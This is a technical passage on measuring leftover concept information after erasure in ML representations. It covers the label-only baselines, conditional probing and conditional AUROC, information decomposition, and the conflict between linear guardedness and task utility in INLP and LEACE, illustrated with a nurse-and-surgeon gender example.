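An erased concept can still be imputed from its correlate if the erased vectors can be used to predict that correlate. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* for online services whose users send a vector computed from a photo instead of the photo. The service needs to predict some label W from the vector, and anyone who can predict W can use it to guess a correlated attribute Z. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, and no technique for computing the vector can prevent it without making the vector less useful for predicting W.

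Stadler and colleagues measured how well a label alone predicts a sensitive attribute, using 13,143 photos of faces with labels such as "Smiling" and "Attractive". Their attacker received only a photo's label and guessed the value of the sensitive attribute that most often went with that label in a fifth of the photos. "Attractive" and "Male" had a correlation of −0.31, which slightly improved the attacker's guesses about gender. Stadler and colleagues pointed out that people who agree to have a service rate their attractiveness may not expect to reveal their gender.

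The amount of unavoidable leakage depends on how well the vectors predict occupation. Suppose an eraser alters the vectors of the nurses and surgeons so that a classifier identifies the occupation correctly for only 90% of each group. The classifier then labels 74% of the women and 26% of the men as nurses, and guessing gender from these labels is right 74% of the time, compared with 80% when the true occupation is known. The label-only baseline assumes perfect knowledge of the occupation, so it is an upper limit on how accurately gender can be guessed through occupation alone.

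Stadler and colleagues also proved that useful vectors generally reveal more than their label does. Their theorem assumes that the input never determines the label with certainty, as with subjective labels such as "Attractive". If a vector's usefulness for the task exceeds γ bits, an attacker can learn more than γ bits about some attribute beyond what the label reveals. That attribute can be any property of the input, even one nobody has thought of. In their experiments, training a network to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced that attribute's leakage, but another attribute then leaked. The theorem thus does not rule out reducing one chosen attribute's leakage to the baseline, which is what concept erasure attempts.

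### What an attack above or below the baseline proves

An attack above the label-only baseline proves that the vectors carry information about the concept beyond the correlate, but an attack below it proves nothing. He and colleagues derived this rule for AUROC. They begin with vectors that add nothing to occupation. Female and male nurses then have the same distribution of vectors, and so do female and male surgeons. Take any score computed from these vectors, with or without the occupation as an extra input, and compare a random woman with a random man:

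- If both have the same occupation, their scores follow the same distribution, so the woman has the higher score half the time, counting ties as half.
- If the woman is a nurse and the man a surgeon, she has the higher score with probability A, the chance that a random nurse scores higher than a random surgeon.
- If the woman is a surgeon and the man a nurse, she has the higher score with probability 1−A.

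In the population of 1,000, these cases make up 32%, 64% and 4% of the pairs. In general, the second case has a share of π₁(1−π₀) and the third a share of (1−π₁)π₀, and the difference between the two shares is β. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\beta\left(A-\frac12\right)$$

A lies between 0 and 1, so the AUROC cannot exceed ½ + |β|/2, which is the label-only baseline. In the example, the AUROC reaches 0.80 only if every nurse scores higher than every surgeon. Vectors of this kind are in effect a noisy copy of the occupation, so they cannot predict gender better than occupation itself does, and they cannot exceed the baseline in accuracy or in bits either. If an attack exceeds the baseline by more than sampling error can explain, the vectors must contain some other information about gender.

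The reverse does not follow, because an eraser can damage the occupational signal and leave another signal about gender intact. Suppose an eraser removes occupation completely but leaves a trace of "she" in the vectors of 65% of the women and 35% of the men, in the same proportions among nurses and surgeons. The best attack on the vectors has an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.80 for occupation alone. The trace has the same AUROC of 0.65 among the nurses alone, where occupation cannot help. Knowing that a person is a nurse already gives 80% confidence that she is a woman, and finding the trace raises this to 88%. An attacker who combines the trace with the occupation reaches an AUROC of 0.85.

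Such cases are harder to notice when the association is strong. He and colleagues showed that pairs with the same value of the correlate make up at most 1−|β| of all pairs, so an attack's success within each occupation then has little effect on its AUROC for the whole population. For example, a score of 1 for male nurses, 2 for female nurses, 3 for male surgeons and 4 for female surgeons ranks every woman above every man in her own occupation, but its AUROC for the whole population is only 0.36, or 0.64 if the order is reversed.

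The equation in the proof also allows a sharper test than the baseline, because A is the AUROC of the same score when it is used to predict occupation. The trace of "she" appears in the vectors of 59% of the nurses and 41% of the surgeons, so A is 0.59. If the vectors contained no information about gender beyond occupation, the AUROC for gender would be 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.09, or about 0.55. It is actually 0.65, so the vectors do contain some, even though this AUROC is below the baseline.

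This test also misses some leaks. Suppose the population had 250 people in each combination of gender and occupation, and one coordinate were 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. Half the women and half the men have a 1, so the coordinate alone doesn't help predict gender. Neither does occupation alone, but the two together determine gender exactly.

### Label-only tests of erased vectors

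Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained neural networks to compress images or speech into a short vector for transmission over a noisy channel, while trying to stop the receiver from inferring a sensitive attribute. Their method fits a separate LEACE eraser for each value of the task label and refits these erasers every five epochs during training, so that the network cannot learn to move the attribute into directions that an earlier eraser did not remove. They compared a nonlinear attacker on the erased vectors with the label-only baseline, which they call the label-only floor and define as the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the task label.

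| | CelebA (faces) | FairFace (faces) | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | Smiling | Gender | Spoken keyword |
| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Race, 7 groups | Speaker group, 10 groups |
| Uniform chance | 50.0% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Label-only floor | 58.0% | 18.9% | 12.7% |
| Attacker, with erasure | 54.8% | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Attacker, without any protection | 56.9% | 17.2% | 10.8% |

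Eid and colleagues concluded that the erased vectors reveal no more about the attribute than the task prediction alone. The one-sided rule does not support this inference. The unprotected vectors are also below the floor on all three datasets, so the comparison does not distinguish a protected release from an unprotected one. Eid and colleagues interpret the results on FairFace and Speech Commands as a sign that there was little to remove. That is plausible for Speech Commands, where they assigned speakers to groups by an arbitrary calculation on their identification numbers, unrelated to their voices.

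They then replaced these groups with ten based on how the speakers sound. A probe on the raw audio features identified the group 56.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for always guessing the largest group. The attacker using the transmitted vectors was right only 22.6% of the time with erasure and 23.3% without protection. Always guessing the largest group would have done better, so this attacker was probably far from the strongest possible. The label-only floor, by contrast, is based on the best possible guess from the label.

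On CelebA, Eid and colleagues tried a larger attacker that trained for ten times as many epochs. Its accuracy on the erased vectors was 53.5%, against 55.2% for the standard attacker on the same models. This makes it less likely that the standard attacker was too weak, but both attackers were tested on the whole population. The erasers work within each group that shares a task label, and testing an attacker separately on smiling and non-smiling faces would have checked that directly. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues ran such a test and found that a patient's chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although the attack on the whole population had stayed below the baseline.

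## What the representation adds beyond the correlate

Conditional information is the information about gender that the erased vector E′ adds when the person's occupation is already known. It separates a flaw in the erasure from a guess that could be made from occupation alone. The measure depends heavily on how the user defines occupation, and it can be positive even when the vectors on their own contain no information about gender.

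### The definition and the chain rule

H(Z|W) is the uncertainty about a person's gender that remains after learning their occupation, and H(Z|E′,W) is the uncertainty that remains after learning both the occupation and the vector. Conditional information is the difference:

$$I(E';Z\mid W)=H(Z\mid W)-H(Z\mid E',W)$$

The conditional mutual information is never negative, because extra evidence cannot increase uncertainty on average. It is zero exactly when E′ and Z are independent within every stratum.

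The chain rule shows how conditional information relates to the total. The occupation and the vector together reduce the uncertainty about gender from H(Z) to H(Z|E′,W). Subtracting H(Z|W) and adding it back splits this reduction into two steps:

$$I(E',W;Z)=\underbrace{H(Z)-H(Z\mid W)}_{I(W;Z)}+\underbrace{H(Z\mid W)-H(Z\mid E',W)}_{I(E';Z\mid W)}$$

The total is therefore the label-only baseline in bits plus whatever the vector adds to it. Using H(Z|E′) in place of H(Z|W) splits the same total into I(E′;Z) + I(W;Z|E′). The two sums are equal, so

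$$I(E';Z\mid W)-I(E';Z)=I(W;Z\mid E')-I(W;Z)$$

Conditional information is smaller than marginal information if knowing the vector makes occupation less useful for guessing gender, as when the vector already contains the occupation, and larger if knowing the vector makes occupation more useful.

Both cases occur in the population of 1,000 nurses and surgeons, where occupation supplies 0.278 bits about gender and leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Three hypothetical erasers each leave a single coordinate in the vectors. The first leaves occupation, the second leaves gender, and the third leaves a mismatch marker, which is 0 for the 800 people who fit the usual pattern (female nurses and male surgeons) and 1 for the other 200.

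| What E′ records | Marginal information | Conditional information | E′ and occupation together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Gender | 1 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Mismatch marker | 0 | 0.722 | 1 |

The marker is 1 for 100 of the 500 women and 100 of the 500 men, so by itself it does not help predict gender. But among people known to be nurses, the marker determines gender. The marker is the exclusive-or (XOR) of W and Z, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. He and colleagues use the same construction with two independent fair coins, which matches the balanced population in the previous section.

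Much of the research on erasure still defines success by the marginal measure. *MUtE* (2026), for example, describes the goal as strict independence between the edited vector and the concept. The mismatch marker meets this condition. The vector that records only occupation fails it, even though that vector adds nothing to what the occupation label already reveals about the concept.

### Conditional probing

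Measuring conditional information in a real model requires trained probes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Conditional probing* (2021), though their aim was to learn what a language model's layers encode about grammar. A probe can often predict a word's part of speech without using the model, because many words almost always have the same one. Researchers had therefore trained one probe on the model's layer and another on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and subtracted the baseline score from the layer score.

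This subtraction goes wrong when the layer and the baseline contain different information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a layer that encodes the part of speech only where the word itself does not settle it. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on the layer scores below a probe on the baseline and the difference is negative, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

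Conditional probing trains two probes, one on the baseline followed by a block of zeros and the other on the baseline followed by the layer's vector. The difference between their scores is the layer's contribution. The zeros are only a placeholder, so the first probe can also be trained on the baseline alone. If the score is log loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information, which is conditional information restricted to what a chosen family of probes can extract.

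To test an eraser, the occupation label takes the place of the baseline and E′ takes the place of the layer. The chain rule then gives the exact error of the simple subtraction:

$$I(E';Z\mid W)-\big[I(E';Z)-I(W;Z)\big]=I(W;Z\mid E')$$

Subtracting occupation's score from the vector's understates the vector's contribution by the amount of information occupation adds once the vector is known. For the mismatch marker, the subtraction gives −0.278 bits, but the marker contributes 0.722. The trace of "she" from the previous section, which appears in the vectors of 400 women and 100 men, is a more ordinary case. The trace and the occupation each supply 0.278 bits, so the subtraction gives zero and the eraser seems to have worked. Together they supply 0.46 bits, so conditional probing would give 0.182 bits for the trace.

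Hewitt and colleagues tested their method on the language models RoBERTa and ELMo, using linear probes and the input layer as the baseline. In ELMo, which has two layers above the input, the subtracted score for parts of speech was 0.20 bits at the lower layer and 0.16 at the upper one, while the conditional score was 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, their published losses imply that the subtracted score fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12, while the conditional score fell only from 0.226 to 0.219. Deep layers do lose information about parts of speech, as earlier work had concluded, but most of it is information that the word itself already provides. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trends.

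The estimates are somewhat noisy. In theory, the conditional score is never below the subtracted one, but for sentiment in ELMo's lower layer, Hewitt and colleagues measured a conditional score of 0.17 bits and a subtracted score of 0.18. Conditional usable information, like the ordinary kind, is never negative, so an estimate slightly below zero means only that the probe did not benefit from the extra input.

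When the method is applied to erasure, a linear probe misses information that depends on a combination of the occupation and the vector. The best linear probe on the occupation and the mismatch marker gives the marker a weight of zero and recovers none of the 0.722 bits. A nonlinear probe, or a separate linear probe for each stratum, recovers all of them.

The other problem can produce a false alarm. A linear probe can make little use of occupation coded as a single number from 1 to 28, so vectors that encode occupation in a more usable form would improve the probe's score even if they contained nothing else. Giving the probe a separate 0-or-1 input for each occupation avoids this.

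### Conditional AUROC

He and colleagues measure the same thing by ranking. Their attacker has the erased vectors and everybody's true task label, and gives each person a score that is supposed to be higher for those with the sensitive attribute. The attacker receives the label even if the hospital would not release it. This gives the attacker at least as much information as any real recipient, so the evaluation does not understate the leakage through lack of access. They then compute the AUROC within each stratum and average the results:

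$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_w v_w\,\text{AUROC}_w,\qquad v_w=\frac{n_{w1}\,n_{w0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}\,n_{u0}}$$

Here n_w1 and n_w0 are the numbers of women and men with occupation w, so each occupation is weighted by its number of woman-man pairs. The measure compares women only with men in the same occupation. If the vectors contain only occupation, the conditional AUROC is 0.5 no matter how strongly gender and occupation are associated. If the vectors record gender, it is 1.

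The mismatch marker shows why the attacker's design matters. A score that rises with the marker ranks every female surgeon above every male surgeon, but every male nurse above every female nurse. Its AUROC is 1 among surgeons and 0 among nurses, for an average of 0.5. An attacker who reverses the score for nurses gets 1 in both strata. Logistic regression, a linear probe, cannot do this even when given the occupation as an input, because that input only adds the same constant to every nurse's score, which leaves their ranking unchanged. He and colleagues therefore also train a small neural network, and recommend reporting each stratum's AUROC separately.

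The weights can make the result depend on very few images. In each test set of the chest X-ray study, about 389 images show a collapsed lung without a chest tube, 251 show both, 3,174 show neither, and only 34 show a tube without a collapsed lung. The stratum without a collapsed lung has about 108,000 pairs and the other has about 98,000, so more than half of the weight in the conditional AUROC goes to pairs that include one of those 34 images. He and colleagues computed the measure on this dataset only when every stratum had at least 20 images of each kind.

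### Scaling by the available headroom

The size of a conditional gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the model's full input predicts it. The gap between them is the headroom. For a conditional probe, the share of the headroom that a representation recovers is

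$$\frac{\text{score with simple inputs and representation}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg tested the idea on small neural networks that learned to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Doing this properly means weighting each study by its precision, which depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies. The networks had to infer this variation from the results. Garg used linear probes to predict the studies' total precision and measured success as the share of variance explained. The simple inputs were the studies' reported sampling errors.

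When Garg switched to data in which sampling error mattered more, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data contained less information about the variation between studies. The network's representation recovered 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't mean the representation became much worse.

The headroom, or the most a representation could add beyond the correlate, shrinks as the association between the concept and the correlate grows. If the original text always reveals gender, the vectors of the nurses and surgeons could add at most 0.722 bits of information about gender beyond what occupation provides. If 95% of the women and 5% of the men were nurses, they could add at most 0.286 bits. A leak of 0.1 bits would be 14% of the headroom in the existing population but 35% in the more segregated one,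 so comparing raw conditional gains across datasets can be misleading.

Dividing by a small headroom exaggerates small differences. Garg re-examined probes that other researchers had used to read users' characteristics from a chat model's internal activations. The gender probe was 94% accurate, but a classifier given only the wording of the conversations reached 92%. With the ceiling set at 100%, the two-point difference is 27% of the headroom, even though the probe's accuracy was within the wording classifier's margin of error (89% to 94%). The share of headroom can also look too large if the estimated ceiling is too low.

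He and colleagues judge an eraser by its retention, which is the conditional AUROC's excess over 0.5 after erasure divided by the excess before erasure. Retention compares the erased vectors with the original vectors, whereas Garg's ratio compares a representation with everything that could be predicted from the input. If the original vectors contained little about gender, retention could therefore be high even though the erased vectors recover only a small share of the headroom.

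### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mismatch marker has more conditional than marginal information, and the occupation coordinate has less. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, which explains both results. It divides what two sources tell about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information appears only when someone has both sources. With E′ and W as the sources and gender as the target:

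$$I(E';Z)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique to }E'$$

$$I(E';Z\mid W)=\text{unique to }E'+\text{synergistic}$$

Marginal information therefore includes whatever the vector merely repeats from the occupation, and conditional information replaces it with whatever emerges from combining the two.

| What E′ records | Redundant | Unique to E′ | Unique to occupation | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
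| Gender | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatch marker | 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.722 |

The two equations, the corresponding one for occupation, and the rule that no part can be negative determine every entry in this table. For the trace of "she", they only limit redundancy to between 0.096 and 0.278 bits, so finding its exact value requires a further definition.

Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy takes the smaller amount of information that either source provides about each value of the target, then averages over the values. The trace provides as much information as the occupation about women, and likewise about men, so the definition counts all 0.278 bits as redundant. The trace then has no unique information, and its entire conditional contribution of 0.182 bits counts as synergy. This is an odd description of a leftover pronoun, and it arises because the definition compares how much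 information the sources provide, not whether they provide the same information.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes an early alternative definition, and *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites many others. The result of an audit that reports only unique information therefore depends on which definition the auditor chooses. Conditional information doesn't depend on that choice, because it is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts however that sum is divided.

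Conditional information minus marginal information equals synergy minus redundancy, however one defines them. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out that synergy and redundancy can both be present at once, so a negative difference shows only that redundancy is larger. A difference of zero does not mean that occupation is irrelevant, because equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out. Reporting both marginal and conditional information is more informative than reporting only their difference.

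### Exempt features and masked discrimination

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) applies the decomposition to discrimination. US employment law lets an employer use a criterion that produces unequal outcomes if it is necessary for the business. For example, a coding test for engineers of safety-critical software might qualify even if men and women score differently on it. Dutta and colleagues call such features critical, and ask how much of the dependence between a model's decisions and a protected attribute is not explained by them. This question has the same form as the erasure question, with the decision in place of E′ and the critical features in place of W.

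One of their examples is an advertisement for a software job that a system shows only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each gender has strong skills, women and men see the advertisement equally often. The decision then has no marginal information about gender, although it excludes exactly the women suited to the job. Once skill is known, however, whether someone sees the advertisement determines their gender, so the conditional information given skill is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. An audit based on unique information would miss the discrimination that conditional information detects.

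But conditional information can also flag a fair decision. Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and conditional information lacks several. It can be positive when the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision. It can also rise when the auditor adds a feature to the exempt list, although exempting more features should never make a decision look less fair. Unique information avoids both defects but misses cases like the job advertisement. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed only from observed data has all six properties. Their own measure has all six but requires a causal model of how the data arose.

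### When conditioning creates the association

Conditioning on W can make an unrelated feature informative about the concept if W depends on both. Suppose a training programme admits every woman who applies and every man with a top test score. Z is 1 for women, T is 1 for applicants with top scores, and W, which indicates admission, is 1 if either Z or T is 1. Half of the applicants are women, half have top scores, and gender and score are independent. The erased vectors record only the test score, so E′ = T.

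The marginal information is zero because the score says nothing about gender. The conditional information comes entirely from those whom the programme admits:

- Three quarters of the applicants get in, and they divide equally into women with top scores, women without, and men with top scores. Two thirds are women, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about gender.
- Someone who is in the programme without a top score must be a woman. This covers one third of the people admitted. Among the rest, women and men are equally common, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains for each of them, or 0.667 bits on average over everyone admitted.
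- The score therefore supplies 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits in this group. The rejected quarter are all men, so the score adds nothing there.

Averaging over all applicants gives 0.75 × 0.252, or about 0.19 bits. Statisticians call W a common effect, or collider, of gender and test score. The conditional AUROC also indicates a leak. Half of the women in the programme lack a top score and none of the men do, so ranking people without a top score above those with one identifies women with an AUROC of 0.75.

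The decomposition is the same here as for the mismatch marker, with zero marginal information and only synergistic conditional information. The two cases differ in what produced the vectors. Changing a nurse's gender would change her mismatch marker, but changing an applicant's gender would not change their test score. No measure computed from E′, Z and W alone can establish this difference, although the swap test can help when the vectors come from texts.

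The vectors still leak gender, but only to a recipient who has the admission list and can therefore identify women who got in without a top score. The 0.19 bits do not show that the model had encoded gender, and it would be a mistake to delete test scores from the vectors to remove gender.

Real occupations are probably common effects to some extent. If men entered nursing only when they had an unusually strong interest in care work, and women entered it for a wider range of reasons, signs of that interest would help identify the men among nurses, even if men and women in general were equally interested. A conditional probe on the biographies would count these signs together with any leftover pronouns.

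### Choosing the conditioning variable

The same vectors can appear to leak gender under one definition of occupation and not under another. A definition that is too coarse makes part of the legitimate correlate look like leakage, as in the earlier example of paediatric surgery. If W distinguishes only nurses from surgeons in that example, vectors that record the specialty carry 0.084 bits of conditional information about gender per surgeon.

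Defining W too finely can hide any failure of erasure. If the labels distinguished "female nurse" from "male nurse", W would determine Z, and conditional information would be zero for every eraser and even for vectors that had not been erased. Gendered job titles such as "actress" determine Z for the people who hold them. Finer labels can also increase conditional information by adding a common effect, as admission did in the training programme. Finally, they divide the data into smaller strata, and any stratum with only women or only men contributes no pairs to the conditional AUROC.

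Errors in the labels also create apparent leakage. Suppose the vectors encode each person's true occupation and nothing else, but the records list the wrong occupation for a random 10% of people in every group. The records then list 370 women and 130 men as nurses, of whom 10 women and 40 men are actually surgeons. A vector showing that a recorded nurse is really a surgeon is therefore evidence that the person is a man. The conditional information given the recorded occupation is 0.105 bits and the conditional AUROC is 0.64, even though the vectors contain nothing beyond the true occupation.

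Errors that depend on gender can hide leakage instead. If the records listed every female surgeon as a nurse, the label would reveal more about gender, and vectors that recorded gender outright would have only 0.39 bits of conditional information instead of 0.722. The occupation labels in the biographies come from the job title in each person's opening line, so a surgeon who introduces herself as a professor counts as a professor. If women and men describe the same job differently, the labels contain errors of both kinds.

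Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores and, where there is no single right choice, reporting results for a series of baselines, each of which includes the one before. He did this for a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A nonlinear probe was 89% accurate at predicting whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The simplest summary of the moves predicted 62% of the squares, so the probe closed 72% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. A summary of which player had placed each disc, ignoring that later moves can flip discs to the other colour, predicted about 80%, and the probe closed 45% of the gap above that baseline.

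A comparable series for an eraser might start with no label, then add broad occupation, then specialty. If the concept can no longer be recovered once specialty is included, this suggests a disagreement about what the correlate covers, which further erasure cannot settle. Recovery that persists at every level is harder to attribute to the choice of W, although label errors and common effects could still explain it. The measurement does not determine who may decide which of these labels is legitimate.

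## Why one representation cannot satisfy both measures

An auditor can report both marginal and conditional information, but the designer of an eraser must choose which to remove. If gender and occupation are associated, vectors that still predict occupation linearly cannot have the same mean for each gender both in the whole population and within each occupation. The problem starts when the eraser estimates what to remove, because in correlated data the directions that predict gender also carry information about occupation.

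### Why a probe for gender also uses occupation

INLP and similar erasers use a probe to locate gender in the vectors. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe can also use occupation, even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

The setup should favour a clean probe, one that uses only gender features. The model that produces the vectors is fixed, and the vectors consist of two separate blocks of coordinates. One block holds the gender features, which would change if the subject's gender changed, and the other holds task features, such as those for occupation. The gender features alone separate women from men perfectly. Training maximises the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest point. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.

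Kumar and colleagues' lemma concerns the clean probe's margin points, the people closest to its boundary. If the task features also separate women from men among these few people, the probe with the largest margin gives the task features some weight. Kumar and colleagues prove this by tilting the clean probe slightly towards the task features without changing the overall size of its weights. Each margin point then moves away from the boundary, because its task features point to the correct side. Other points may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

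The population of 1,000 nurses and surgeons can illustrate the lemma. Suppose each vector has a gender coordinate and an occupation coordinate, and the gender signal is weaker in people who fit the usual pattern than in those who do not:

| Group | Gender coordinate | Occupation coordinate | Vector after one INLP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 female nurses | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 400 male surgeons | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
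| 100 female surgeons | 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| 100 male nurses | −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. Its margin points are the female nurses and male surgeons, and among these, occupation also separates the women from the men. A probe that weights the two coordinates equally also classifies everyone correctly, but its margin is √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible. Training therefore produces a gender probe that relies on occupation as much as on gender.

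### How repeated projection damages the task

INLP removes the direction that the probe uses, which in this example is the diagonal between the two coordinates. The female nurses and male surgeons now have identical vectors, as the last column of the table shows, so the best occupation classifier gives 600 correct answers instead of 1,000. Gender can still be partly predicted, because the female surgeons and male nurses remain at different points. INLP would then train a second probe on the one remaining direction and remove that direction too, which gives everyone the same vector.

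Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. If the probe uses both kinds of features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot separate them because a projection is not reversible. If the probe uses only task features, the first step damages the task and leaves the concept untouched. Each further step that removes a new direction shrinks the vectors, so enough steps can destroy all the information in them.

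To test this, they built text data in which the task was to detect whether a sentence contains a number word, such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. They made number-word sentences longer and varied the share of examples in which the two labels agreed, starting at 50%, which means no correlation, and going up. (In the population of nurses and surgeons, gender and occupation agree in this sense for 80% of people.) They trained the task classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to use sentence length, and a good eraser should leave it unchanged.

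INLP instead reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, or chance, at every degree of correlation tested, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, although the classifier had not depended on length before the erasure.

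They repeated the test with RoBERTa on three real datasets. In one, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". On this dataset, classifiers fell to random guessing whenever the labels were correlated. The other two datasets consist of tweets labelled with the author's gender or race, and accuracy on them fell below 60%. The classifiers were frozen, so their accuracy would also drop if a projection changed how the vectors encode the task in a way that a retrained classifier could handle. The results therefore overstate how much task information INLP destroys, but not how much it damages a model that isn't retrained.

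Amnesic probing erases a concept from a frozen model's representations and checks whether task performance drops. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can produce a false positive, since erasure can also remove correlated features. A researcher who erased gender with INLP could therefore conclude that an occupation classifier relies on gender when it uses only occupation features.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. On the contradiction data, it lowered the probe's accuracy only to a level above 50%, and that level rose with the agreement between the labels. Kumar and colleagues note that this would happen even if training had removed every concept feature, since the task features still predict the concept that well. They add that an accuracy at this level does not prove that the concept features are gone, for the same reason that an attack below the label-only baseline does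 not.

### The two parts of the covariance with gender

LEACE does not train a probe, so the lemma does not apply to it. But LEACE uses the covariance between the vectors and gender to choose what to remove, and gender's association with occupation directly affects that covariance. He and colleagues split the covariance into two parts.

Let q be the share of people who are nurses. For nurses (w = 1) and surgeons (w = 0), let μ_w be the average vector, ρ_w the share of women, and c_w the covariance between the vectors and gender within that occupation. By the law of total covariance, the covariance in the whole population is the average covariance within the occupations plus the covariance between the occupations' averages.

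The average within the occupations is (1−q)c₀ + qc₁. The other part depends on two quantities that vary only with occupation, the average vector and the share of women. Going from surgeons to nurses changes the average vector by μ₁−μ₀ and the share of women by ρ₁−ρ₀. The covariance between two such quantities is the product of these changes and the variance of the occupation label, q(1−q). Therefore

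$$\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z)=\underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1}_{\text{within occupations}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{through occupation}}$$

For a simple case, let each vector record gender (1 for women, 0 for men) and occupation (1 for nurses, 0 for surgeons):

| | Within occupations | Through occupation | Total covariance with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender coordinate | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
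| Occupation coordinate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Women and men in the same occupation differ only in the gender coordinate. Across the whole population, they also differ by 0.6 on average in the occupation coordinate, because a larger share of women are nurses. LEACE uses the population-wide difference, so the direction it removes contains 0.6 units of occupation for every unit of gender.

In this case, the LEACE formula sets the gender coordinate to 0.5 for everyone, then lowers the occupation coordinate by 0.3 for women and raises it by 0.3 for men. The female nurses are now at 0.7, the male nurses at 1.3, the female surgeons at −0.3 and the male surgeons at 0.3. Both genders average 0.5, as linear guardedness requires, but within each occupation every man has a higher value than every woman. LEACE has moved the gender information from its own coordinate into the occupation coordinate. Because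 the four values are distinct, a nonlinear probe can recover everyone's gender from the occupation coordinate without the occupation label.

If the vectors had recorded only occupation, LEACE would have had no gender signal for shifting women and men in opposite directions. It could have equalised the means only by deleting the occupation coordinate. The eraser therefore either loses occupation or keeps a difference between women and men in the same occupation.

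### Proof that the two conditions conflict

He and colleagues proved that every linearly guarded representation faces this choice, whatever eraser produced it. Take any linear score computed from E′, and suppose that women and men in the same occupation have the same average score. Call this average g₁ for nurses and g₀ for surgeons. Since a share π₁ of the women and π₀ of the men are nurses, the average scores are

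$$\text{women: } g_0+\pi_1(g_1-g_0),\qquad \text{men: } g_0+\pi_0(g_1-g_0)$$

If women and men have the same average score within each occupation, their overall averages differ by β(g₁−g₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero for every linear score. When β is not zero, g₁ must therefore equal g₀, so the score does not distinguish the average nurse from the average surgeon. If linear guardedness holds and a linear score does distinguish them, women and men must have different average scores in at least one occupation.

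The same calculation gives the size of the difference. Suppose nurses score d points higher than surgeons among both women and men. Women then average 0.8d above female surgeons, and men average 0.2d above male surgeons. The two averages can be equal only if female surgeons score 0.6d below male surgeons, which also puts female nurses 0.6d below male nurses. In general the offset is −βd. When LEACE edited the two coordinates, d was 1, so the gap was 0.6.

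The offset can also be confined to one occupation. If all surgeons score 0, female nurses score 1 and male nurses score 4, both genders average 0.8. The score reveals gender among the nurses but not among the surgeons, and the gap between the occupations is four times as large for men as for women.

The conflict depends on the association between gender and occupation, but LEACE can leave a gender signal within occupations even when there is no association. For a binary concept, LEACE removes a single direction, so if gender appears along one direction among nurses and another among surgeons, it cannot remove both. He and colleagues proved that LEACE leaves a linear signal within at least one stratum in every such case, including when β is zero.

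### What the offset costs the task

The offset makes occupation harder to predict because it brings female nurses closer to male surgeons, shrinking the gap between them from d to 0.4d. It also widens the gap between male nurses and female surgeons to 1.6d, but this matters much less, because only 4% of nurse-surgeon pairs consist of a male nurse and a female surgeon, while 64% consist of a female nurse and a male surgeon. The offset does not affect the remaining 32%, which are pairs of the same gender.

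He and colleagues derived a formula for the loss. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and that erasure changes nothing but the offset. If a linear score distinguishes nurses from surgeons of the same gender with AUROC A, then after erasure

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{female nurse, male surgeon}}=\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big),\qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{male nurse, female surgeon}}=\Phi\big((1+\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

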